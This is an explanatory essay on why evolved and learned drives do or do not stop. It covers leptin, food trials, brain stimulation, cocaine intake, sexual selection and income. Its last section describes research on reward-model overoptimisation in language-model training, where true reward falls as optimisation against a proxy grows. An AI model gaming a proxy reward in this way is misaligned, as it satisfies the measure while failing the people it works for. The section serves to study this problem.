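A few children have a genetic fault that leaves them without leptin. *Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction* (Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues, 2002) describes three such children, all severely obese, who received daily leptin injections for between 10 months and just over four years. To measure appetite, the researchers let each child eat freely from a test meal after an overnight fast. The first child they had studied ate all 1,670 kcal of the original meal. They could not tell how much more the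 child would have eaten, so they increased the meal to 4,400 kcal for later tests. Leptin brought a lasting reduction in appetite and body fat.

*Leptin Replacement Improves Cognitive Development* reports the daily food intake of one boy with the same deficiency. He ate 2,709 kcal a day before treatment and 1,751 in the fourth week. His intake rose to 2,594 after a year, then fell to 2,194 after two years, which was 106 per cent of the recommended amount for his age and size. These figures come from a single growing child, so we shouldn't read too much into the rise after a year.

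Leptin also has to work properly to curb appetite. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* describes a brother and sister, aged six and nine, whose blood contained defective, inactive leptin. Both overate severely until they received working leptin.

*Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* (2026) explains that most people with obesity, unlike the people in these cases, already have high leptin and respond poorly to it, so giving them more is not a general treatment. Leptin seems to be better at signalling a shortage of fat than at preventing a surplus. In a small experiment reported in *Leptin alters energy intake and fat mass but not energy expenditure*, lean people ate more than usual at a meal after a 72-hour fast. When they received leptin during the fast, they ate 17.3 per cent less at that meal. Their falling leptin had probably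 contributed to their hunger.

This is close to the one-sided drive described earlier. It makes sense if starvation was the greater danger for most of our ancestors, although that is a guess about history.

### Reward as movement towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out the theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which, as described earlier, reward is the reduction in drive. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities, such as water, glucose and temperature, each with a set point, and define the drive as:

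D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m control the shape of the curve. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because the model then reproduces several facts about animals, such as that food is worth more to a hungrier animal and less to one that is also very thirsty.

Suppose water is the only quantity, its set point is 10, and each sip adds 2. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from 10.

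| Water before the sip | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | −12 |

The sip is the same in every row, but it is very rewarding to a thirsty animal and punishing to a full one, so the animal drinks until it reaches 10 and then stops. The reward also depends on the size of the drink. For an animal at 4, a single gulp of 6 is worth 36, a gulp of 12 is worth nothing, and anything larger is worse than not drinking. Here the reward peaks at a certain amount, whereas Iatridi and colleagues measured a peak at a certain sweetness.

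The theory also shows why such an animal can't gain overall by making itself thirsty to enjoy a drink. The three sips that take it from 4 to 10 give a reward of 20 + 12 + 4 = 36, which equals the drive it started with. If it let itself dry out to 4 again, it would lose 36 on the way down and gain 36 on the way back. If the reward counted only the relief and not the discomfort before it, the animal would gain 36 from each cycle.

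Discounting later rewards makes the cycle a net loss, because the gain comes after the cost. It also gives the animal a reason to hurry. If γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, then for any path that ends at the set point:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of the later drives

The starting drive is fixed, so the animal can increase its total reward only by reducing its later deviations. This proves the earlier statement that maximising this reward amounts to minimising deviation from the set point. With γ = 0.9, the three sips are worth 20 + 10.8 + 3.24 = 34.04, while a single gulp of 6 is worth the full 36 because it reaches the set point at once.

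### Where taste misleads the body

An animal must judge how useful a mouthful of food is before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the animal estimates from taste and smell how much the food will help, and that this estimate determines the reward. The food's actual contents determine how the animal's internal state changes. The equivalence between reward and stability holds only if the estimates are right on average.

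This split explains a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Those that received the water by mouth learned to peck and kept going until they had drunk enough. Those that received it through a tube into the stomach never took up pecking, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. When animals received some water by each route, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. Taste made drinking rewarding, and the water inside the body made the animals stop.

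The model also fits sham feeding. Suppose an animal whose internal state is at 4 takes sips that taste as though they contain 2 units of water, but all the water drains away. Every sip is worth 20 because the animal's internal state never changes. In the model, the animal would keep drinking unless it learned to distrust the taste. Saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories, is a milder example of the same error.

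For very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for each portion, however full the animal is. When the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the portion. In the example above, a flavouring worth 8 per sip would raise the effective set point from 10 to 12. The sip at 10 would be worth +4 instead of −4, so the animal would take it. At 12, the next sip would be worth −4, so the animal would stop.

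A bonus for taste therefore moves the stopping point without removing it, but only because each extra sip adds a larger penalty than the last. If a surplus carried no penalty, as in a fully one-sided drive, any bonus above zero would keep the animal drinking indefinitely. So a set point limits an agent only if the penalty for overshooting grows faster than whatever else the agent gains from continuing.

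Keramati and Gutkin chose the model's bonus to represent overeating, so their simulated animals' overeating doesn't confirm the model. They also say that the theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, and that extending it to others, such as companionship or novelty, remains a challenge.

### The same brakes with different food

If palatable food raises the stopping point, people who move from simple food to a modern industrial diet should eat more and then level off. In 2019 Hall and colleagues tested part of this in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* summarises the design. Twenty adults lived in a research unit for four weeks and spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products with ingredients not used in home cooking,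 such as corn syrup and emulsifiers. Meals on both diets offered the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. Each person received about twice as much food as they needed and ate as much as they liked.

Participants ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet, according to *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity*. *The Consumption of Ultra-Processed Foods and Non-communicable Diseases in Latin America* reports that they gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other.

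Participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, so the extra eating is hard to explain by greater pleasure. Something about the ultra-processed food seems to have weakened or delayed the signals that normally end a meal. Appetite still limited how much people ate, though. An extra 508 kcal is a lot, but it is far less than the surplus they were served. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a later analysis of the same meals, also found that people respond to the number of calories in energy-rich meals.

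A fault in the mechanisms that stop eating can easily go unnoticed. *Intact vagal gut‐brain signalling prevents hyperphagia and excessive weight gain* describes an experiment in which researchers disabled nerve fibres that carry signals from the gut to the brain in rats. On ordinary laboratory chow, the treated rats ate no more and gained no more weight than normal rats, so observing them only on chow would have suggested that they didn't need those nerves. When they first encountered a diet high in fat and sugar, they immediately started overeating.

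Ultra-processed food doesn't always lead to weight gain. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, a 2025 trial in England, put 55 overweight or obese adults on each kind of diet for eight weeks. Both diets followed the national guidelines on healthy eating. Participants could again eat as much as they liked, and they lost 1.05 per cent of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2.06 per cent on the minimally processed one. Most of them had previously been getting at least half their calories from ultra-processed food, so following the guidelines may have made even the ultra-processed diet better than their usual one. The difference between the diets was in the same direction as in Hall's trial, but the content of the food clearly matters as well as the processing.

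None of these trials lasted long enough to show where weight would settle. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* (2026) cites studies on several continents in which people gained more weight over the years the more ultra-processed food they ate. It cautions that such studies can't separate the effect of processing from that of the rest of a person's diet, and that a two-week trial is a poor guide to weight over many years.

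### Strengthening the brakes

Drugs that imitate gut hormones allow the opposite test, because they strengthen the feedback without changing the food. In *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025) gave 114 adults tirzepatide, the older drug liraglutide, or a placebo for six weeks. Tirzepatide imitates two hormones that the gut releases after a meal. The researchers measured how much each person ate at a lunch with unlimited food.

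| Group | Lunch before treatment | Change at week 3 | Change at week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 893 kcal | −8 kcal | +28 kcal |
| Liraglutide | 1,045 kcal | −299 kcal | −315 kcal |
| Tirzepatide | 926 kcal | −532 kcal | −658 kcal |

Appetite in the placebo group seems to level off, though at a high level. Its members weighed 98 kg on average, and most were obese, but they ate almost the same lunch on all three occasions and their average weight barely changed. If their appetites had no limit, we would expect them to eat whatever was available, or at least to eat erratically. However, one laboratory meal is a narrow measure, and people may restrain themselves when researchers are weighing the leftovers.

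People on tirzepatide also felt less hungry before eating, had weaker cravings for sweet and fatty food, and were less prone to overeat when they saw food or felt stressed. Their cravings for fruit and vegetables did not change. Their scores for deliberate restraint did not rise significantly more than in the placebo group, so they don't seem to have eaten less through willpower. A stronger satiety signal apparently reduced their desire for food as well as ending meals earlier.

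Nausea could also explain why people on tirzepatide ate less. They reported more of it than people on the placebo, although few reported it on the days of the test lunches. Several of the researchers also worked for Eli Lilly, which makes the drug. But the effect is large, and other drugs of this kind produce it too. *A Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Malnutrition and Metabolic Failure* (2026), which covers 19 trials, reports that a high oral dose of semaglutide, a related drug, cut energy intake by 39 per cent by week 20. The review examines the risk that people whose appetite falls this far will eat too little to stay well nourished.

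## Evolved drives with weak or missing brakes

The sham-feeding monkeys kept drinking because little of the food reached the intestine, where signals that end a meal arise. Some drives may never have had such signals. The best-known candidates are animals' preference for exaggerated imitations over the real thing, lever-pressing by rats to stimulate their own brains, drug use, ornaments such as the peacock's tail, and the human wish for money. Most of these have some limit, though often not one that protects the animal.

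### Eggs, bills and beer bottles

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated object that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous around 1950. An oystercatcher given a choice between its own egg and a giant one tried to sit on the giant one. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen found they pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

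Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends took the egg experiments much further. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he and his students replaced real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling with about 200 fakes, some square, glass or gigantic. The gulls often preferred eggs larger than their own.

Tinbergen's work on chicks is less clear-cut than textbooks suggest. Carel ten Cate compared Tinbergen's publications and found that the account of the data changed over the years, according to an abstract reproduced in Machteld (2013). These doubts led ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) to repeat the experiment in *Tinbergen revisited*. The doubts concern a test of the patch's presence, colour and position, not the red rod or the giant eggs.

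Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* that males of an Australian jewel beetle species tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. When the researchers put four bottles on open ground, two attracted beetles within half an hour. According to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. One stayed on while ants bit its genitals. The bottles were dry, so beer was not the attraction. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were attracted by the glass's colour and the light reflecting from its small bumps, both of which resemble a female's wing cases.

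The researchers ran a small test with only bottles, so it doesn't show that a male would choose a bottle over a female. It may matter more that the males stayed than that they came. If something about a real mating normally ends the attempt, a bottle would never supply it, and the beetle would be in much the same position as a monkey with an open stomach tube. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

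### Why a response can keep rising

Selection acts only on choices that animals face. Suppose no gull's egg is ever longer than 8 cm. A gull that prefers the egg closest to 8 cm and a gull that prefers the largest egg will then make the same choices and raise the same number of chicks. They would choose differently only if offered a longer egg, such as a 20 cm egg supplied by a biologist. If preferring the largest egg takes less neural circuitry, that may well be the rule that evolves.

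Some small cichlid fish shelter in empty snail shells. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, researchers offered them printed replicas with features up to three standard deviations beyond the average for real shells. The most common preference curve was still rising at that limit. Fish with this preference would rarely get to act on it in a lake, because shells that extreme are hard to find. However, the experiment tested only plausible shell shapes, so the curve may turn down beyond that range.

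According to the same study, a taste for extremes can evolve if animals gain more by preferring slightly exaggerated objects than they lose by sometimes picking one that is too exaggerated. An extreme response can also arise when one object combines several attractive features. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* notes that when the effects of such features add up, the combination can be more attractive than almost any natural object.

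Learning can also push a favourite beyond anything in the animal's experience. Suppose an animal gets a reward at stimuli of size 10 and none at size 8. It generalises from both lessons, so its response to a new size x might be:

e^(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.5e^(−(x − 8)²/8)

The first term is attraction spreading out from the rewarded size. The second is avoidance spreading out from the unrewarded one.

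| Size | Response |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 10.6 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 0.13 |

The animal responds most at about 10.6, a size that never brought a reward, because as size increases above 10, attraction at first falls more slowly than avoidance. Psychologists call this peak shift. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees showed a weak form of it, visiting a new stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself.

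In peak shift, the response still falls once it passes the new peak, and in the table it has almost gone by 14. The review *Endless forms of sexual selection* therefore distinguishes peak shift from an open-ended curve, where the response continues to rise. Only an open-ended curve supports the idea of pursuit without limit. An animal that prefers one exaggerated model to the natural object could have either kind of response.

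### Rats at the lever

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to receive a weak electric current through a wire in the brain. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes later experiments in which each press of a pedal delivered at most half a second of current, so a rat had to keep pressing to get more. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. Some rats with the wire in the most effective place pressed 7,000 times an hour.

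One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed a pedal for current more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Others crossed an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, and endured more pain for the current than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal.

But satiation depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the septal area of the forebrain pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day. At some sites hunger made rats press faster, and at others testosterone did. One castrated male ignored the current when its testosterone was low and worked for it when injections raised the level. The electrodes seem to have activated ordinary drives, some of which were still partly regulated in the usual way.

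Brain stimulation got its reputation for overriding hunger from an experiment that Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy published in 1965. For one hour a day, their rats could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of that hour pressing for stimulation that they starved.

In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) studied why some rats give up food or water for electrical brain stimulation. They gave 16 rats half an hour a day in which to earn either stimulation or their only water, and later repeated the test with food. Eight rats almost entirely gave up both water and food for the stimulation, and the other eight gave up neither. Seven of the eight self-depriving rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and none of the other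 eight did.

One possible explanation was that the current made the rats feel full. To test this, Rossi and Stutz recorded the pattern of stimulation that each rat had chosen, then played it back while the rat could press only for food or water. The rats ate and drank about as much as usual, so the current evidently hadn't suppressed their hunger or thirst, and they had chosen it over food and water because they preferred it.

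Rats that starved while pressing a lever for brain stimulation are the clearest case of an animal pursuing a proxy until it dies, but the feeding schedule contributed. A rat that can eat for only half an hour a day misses much of its food if it spends 20 minutes of that time pressing the lever. In a 1964 study, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer let rats stimulate themselves around the clock with food always available, and the rats still took breaks to eat, drink and sleep. Starvation required both a very strong reward and a schedule that made the rats choose between stimulation and eating.

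Rats don't seek the strongest possible current either. Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows records from two rats that each had two levers. Both levers delivered the same burst of stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly for next time and the other lowered it. By switching between them, one rat kept the current within a narrow range for four hours and the other for six. They preferred a particular intensity and kept working for more stimulation at that level. This is only two rats, but Iatridi's tests of sweetness and the sham-feeding experiments suggest that food also has a preferred intensity and no obvious limit on amount.

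### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing that wanting and liking are separate, so a rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour is not necessarily in ecstasy. Berridge uses "liking" to mean the pleasure that something gives, and "wanting" to mean the pull that makes an animal seek it.

Berridge measures liking by rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips normally at sugar. Conversely, Berridge and Valenstein found in 1991 that stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, but the rats showed no more signs of liking the food than they did without stimulation, and if anything more signs of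 disgust.

Facial reactions are an indirect measure of pleasure and work much better for tastes than for electric currents or drugs. But the two experiments separate wanting from pleasure in both directions, which is hard to explain if wanting is only a forecast of pleasure. Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that addictive drugs sensitise the wanting system, so a user can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less.

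An animal may therefore keep pursuing a reward after the pleasure it gives levels off. A brake changes an animal's behaviour only if it reduces wanting. Fullness does this, but an electrode in a particular brain tract can apparently produce wanting that fullness doesn't reduce.

### Cocaine at a steady level

In a 1985 study, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise gave rats unlimited access to intravenous heroin or cocaine for 30 days. Thirty-six per cent of the heroin group and 90 per cent of the cocaine group died. *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, a newspaper report from the time, says that rats on heroin kept their weight and groomed normally, while those on cocaine tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47 per cent of their weight.

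A moderate amount of a toxic drug can kill if taken for long enough, so those deaths don't show that the rats wanted as much cocaine as possible. Within a session, rats seem to regulate their intake somewhat like a thermostat. Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), in *Satiety threshold*, found that a rat takes another dose when the cocaine in its body falls to about 1.7 mg per kg of body weight, and rarely does so above that level.

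The timing follows from simple arithmetic. A dose raises the level from the threshold to the threshold plus the dose, and the rat waits until the body has cleared the difference. Tsibulsky and Norman, in *A program for the design and analysis of drug self-administration studies*, give the waiting time as:

T = ln(1 + dose/threshold) × half-life/0.693

The half-life is the time in which the body clears half the drug, which they estimated at 8.2 minutes. With those figures, the equation gives these intakes:

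| Dose per injection | Time between injections | Intake per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg/kg | 3.1 minutes | 9.8 mg/kg |
| 1 mg/kg | 5.5 minutes | 11.0 mg/kg |
| 2 mg/kg | 9.2 minutes | 13.0 mg/kg |
| 4 mg/kg | 14.3 minutes | 16.8 mg/kg |

When each injection is eight times as large, the rats in the model take only 1.7 times as much cocaine. An animal that wanted all it could get would press as fast as possible at every dose, and so take eight times as much. Tsibulsky and Norman also tested the threshold directly by giving rats a slow infusion that held their cocaine level slightly above it. The rats stopped taking cocaine for as long as the infusion lasted.

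*The progressive ratio and fixed ratio 1 schedules of cocaine self-administration* (Tsibulsky and Norman, 2022) reports that six rats did almost all their pressing while their cocaine level was between the satiety threshold and a lower threshold about a third as high. Within that range, they would press hundreds of times without getting a dose. Below the lower threshold, they stopped. Neither threshold changed much in more than five months.

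So the rat limits its cocaine level but has no comparable limit on how long it maintains that level. With doses of 1 mg/kg, a rat that never paused would take about 260 mg/kg in a day without ever exceeding the threshold by more than a single dose. Bozarth and Wise's rats alternated between binges and short breaks, but the calculation shows how a drive with a working brake can still be lethal.

The brake may also weaken. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes rats that had access to cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day. Only the six-hour group took more from day to day. Before their intake rose, those rats had begun to need a stronger current for brain stimulation to be rewarding, which suggests that ordinary rewards had become less rewarding. If the set point rises as the animal approaches it, intake can climb for weeks even though each session looks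 well regulated. A rising set point fits poorly with the stable thresholds that Tsibulsky and Norman measured, but differences in access may explain the discrepancy.

### Sweetened water against cocaine

A strong drive can still lose to an alternative. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between an injection of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to saccharin-sweetened water. The rats sampled each option twice before choosing, and 94 per cent of them preferred the saccharin.

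The researchers then tried to reverse the result. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and required more lever presses for both rewards, but the rats still preferred saccharin. Eleven rats had previously had access to cocaine for six hours a day and had greatly increased their intake. After ten days of choices, none preferred cocaine. Rats in the main experiment took an average of about three doses of cocaine a day, including the samples. With nothing else on offer, they would have taken about 30 in the same time.

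Lenoir and colleagues concluded that the reward value of cocaine is bounded. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that rats don't prefer cocaine to every other reward. It also doesn't show whether the rats would have become sated with saccharin, because each choice of saccharin gave them at most 0.3 ml. Even a rat that chose it every time got about 3 ml a day, far too little to fill it up. Saccharin has no calories, so the reward the rats preferred to cocaine was also a proxy.

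Later work suggests that the preference is more conditional. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* accepts that most rats prefer sugar to cocaine, but cites experiments in which changing the dose, effort required or delay reversed the choice. Lenoir and colleagues mention monkeys that chose high doses of cocaine over food despite severe weight loss, although the food was usually dry and not very sweet. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats almost always chose alcohol over the company of another rat, whereas in earlier experiments the chance of company had reduced rats' use of heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine.

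Bozarth and Wise's rats had little else to do, so their death rate is a poor estimate of the rate among animals with good alternatives. But a competing reward is a different kind of limit from satiety, because it depends on the animal comparing the two rewards and disappears when the alternative is removed.

### Runaway sexual selection

In sexual selection, a preference can grow over generations even if no individual animal is insatiable. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher described how in 1930. Suppose some females prefer males with long tails. Their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters tend to inherit the preference, so genes for the two become associated. Long-tailed males then leave more offspring because females choose them, and those offspring are more likely than average to carry the preference. As the preference spreads along with long tails, even longer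 tails become an advantage in mating.

Russell Lande turned this into a mathematical model in 1981. A simplified version needs only two averages. Let t be the average tail length, measured from the length that is best for survival, and p the average strength of the females' preference. The net selection on males for longer tails is:

s = p − t/w

Here w is large if long tails do little harm. In each generation, t changes by ½Gs and p changes by ½Bs, where G is the genetic variation in tail length and B is the strength of the genetic association between tail length and preference. The half appears because only males undergo selection. The preference changes only through this genetic association, because selection doesn't act on it directly.

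Evolution stops when s is zero, which happens whenever t = wp. A strong enough preference can balance a tail of any length, so the model has no single stopping point.

Whether a population reaches such a balance depends on how s changes. Each generation, it changes by ½s(B − G/w). With G = 1 and w = 10, the critical value of B is 0.1. If B is 0.05, s shrinks by 2.5 per cent a generation and the tail's length settles. If B is 0.2, the process runs away, with s growing by 5 per cent a generation and doubling about every 14 generations.

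Harm to survival stops the process only if it rises faster than the opposing preference. It does in the first case. In the second, each extra centimetre does more harm than the last, but the preference grows faster still, so the tail lengthens without limit in the model. In reality, the harm must eventually rise more steeply than the straight line t/w, since a bird with a long enough tail can't escape a cat. If the harm term grows with the cube of t, for example, it overtakes any preference that grows in proportion to t, and s falls to zero. The same condition applied to Keramati and Gutkin's overeating animals.

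The disadvantages of being choosy can matter even more. Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed in 1991 that if choosiness lowers a female's fitness at all, for example through time spent searching, selection acts directly on the preference and leaves a single possible equilibrium instead of a line of them.

Lande also considered females who each have a favourite tail length and dislike anything longer. Tail length can still run away, because the favourite itself changes from one generation to the next. A peak in every female's preference therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on tail length over many generations.

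Some parts of Fisher's process are well documented. In 1982 Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds in Kenya, and these males attracted more nesting females than males with normal tails. Females would evidently accept longer tails than males had evolved. Evidence that Fisher's process produced the tails is much weaker, because females might also prefer long tails as a sign of health. *Endless forms of sexual selection* describes a heated dispute over whether biologists should treat Fisher's process as the default explanation.

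### Money and status

Money is a good test of a human drive with no bodily limit on how much a person can take in, because people can store it indefinitely and use it to buy almost anything else they want.

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in 2021. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) used reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who recorded how they felt when prompted by their phones at random moments.

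"Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved" found a plateau only among the least happy fifth or so of people, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly changed. The paper suggests that the misery remaining above that level comes from things money can't fix, such as heartbreak or depression. For most people, happiness kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of income, and among the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000.

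A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but each equal gain in happiness takes a larger increase in income. Across a 17-fold difference in household income, from $15,000 to $250,000, median happiness rose by about five points on a 100-point scale. If the same curve continued, the next five points would require an income of about $4.2 million. Someone earning $1 million would gain a tenth as much from an extra $1,000 as someone earning $100,000. The curve can't continue for ever, because the scale ends at 100, but the data include too few very rich people to show where it levels off.

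The study compares different people, so it doesn't prove that a pay rise would make a given person happier by the same amount. It also measures how people feel, not how hard they try to get richer. Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking, and a billionaire who works weekends to earn more might have stopped enjoying the extra money long ago.

People may keep pursuing wealth for status after more of it stops making them more comfortable. If someone wants to be richer than their neighbours, no fixed sum is enough, because the neighbours can get richer too. Each person could have the finite aim of being slightly ahead, and the group would still compete without end.

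### Where selection builds a brake

One hypothesis that would explain all these cases is that selection builds a brake on a drive only where excess was both within reach and harmful in the past. A brake gave animals no advantage if excess was out of reach, and would only have made them miss opportunities if excess was harmless. The cost-benefit argument in the cichlid study is similar, as is Lenoir and colleagues' speculation that intense sweetness overwhelms self-control because most mammals evolved where sugar was scarce.

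The table sets the hypothesis against the evidence. The two middle columns are partly guesses about the past.

| Drive | Was excess reachable? | Was it costly? | What limits it now | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Yes | Yes | Signals from the gut and body | Good |
| Retrieving large eggs | No | Never arose | Little or nothing in the range tested | Good |
| Storing body fat | Sometimes | Less so than starvation | Leptin, weakly | Fair |
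| Intensity of sweetness | Seldom, in honey | Doubtful | A peak in about half of people | Poor |
| Current in the brain | No | Never arose | A preferred intensity | Poor |
| Level of cocaine | No | Never arose | A satiety threshold | Poor |
| Feeding a cuckoo chick | Yes | Yes | Very little | Poor |
| Preferring long tails | Yes | Yes, for males | Little in the preference itself | Poor |

Rats limit their intake of electrical brain stimulation and cocaine, which is hard to explain by selection alone. Selection can't have built these limits for the purpose, since no wild rat ever had an electrode in its hypothalamus. They may be by-products. A strong current can spread into neighbouring tissue where stimulation is unpleasant, as Olds found in the middle of the hypothalamus, and a high level of cocaine may disrupt lever pressing or activate a brake that evolved for something else. This explanation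 is plausible, but it implies that some limits are side effects of how the animal's body works, regardless of what its ancestors faced.

Cuckoo hosts pose the opposite problem. Lenoir and colleagues cite birds that respond to a cuckoo chick's exaggerated begging call and feed it at the expense of their own young. Cuckoos have exploited hosts for a very long time, so this excess was reachable, and parents that raise a cuckoo can lose a whole brood. Yet hosts still have little defence at the feeding stage. A parent that ignored unusually loud begging might also starve its own hungriest chick, so the brake could be more harmful than the occasional cuckoo. The hypothesis therefore needs a third condition, that a brake must not do more harm than the excess it prevents.

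Long tails in male animals suggest that a drive can also have a weak brake when most of the harm it causes falls on another animal. Females prefer the long tails, but males carry them. Selection limits tail length because long-tailed males die more often, but it has little effect on the female preference. When choosing a mate reduces a female's own survival or reproduction, the models predict that her preference will become more modest.

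Because the hypothesis has four conditions and the ancestral past can be described in many ways, almost any result could be made to fit. A fairer test would fix the prediction before the experiment. For cichlids, researchers could 3D-print shells far larger than any snail produces and compare populations from lakes that differ in the largest shells available. If the hypothesis is right, preference should decline at the largest sizes only where oversized shells were common enough, and bad enough to live in, that choosing them harmed the fish's ancestors.

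## True reward as optimisation against a reward model increases

Hypotheses about evolved brakes depend partly on guesses about the ancestral past. Reward models are easier to study because researchers can build one, optimise against it as hard as they like, and measure both the proxy score and the true reward throughout.

### The founding experiment

In 2022 Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Measuring true reward with people would have required a huge number of judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then used the gold model's scores to measure how true reward changed as they optimised against each proxy.

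They optimised against the proxies by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats of KL divergence), and by reinforcement learning. They set the starting model's average gold score to zero, so a negative score means that optimisation made the answers worse than the starting model's.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the curves well:

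- Best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. Both depend on the reward model, and their values for one method don't carry over to the other.

The best-of-n formula has the stronger support. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

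True reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). True reward returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. True reward returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

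The table uses invented coefficients. α is 1 for both methods, and β is 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
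| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 64 | about 10²⁸ | −4.80 | −0.32 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5, but reaching a d of 5 would mean drawing about 200 billion answers to one question, which is impractical. The real experiment ended at a d of about 3.2, where a curve like this one has lost only a little of its gain, so the fall to zero and below is extrapolation. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and a long run can easily pass the peak.

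### What moved the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

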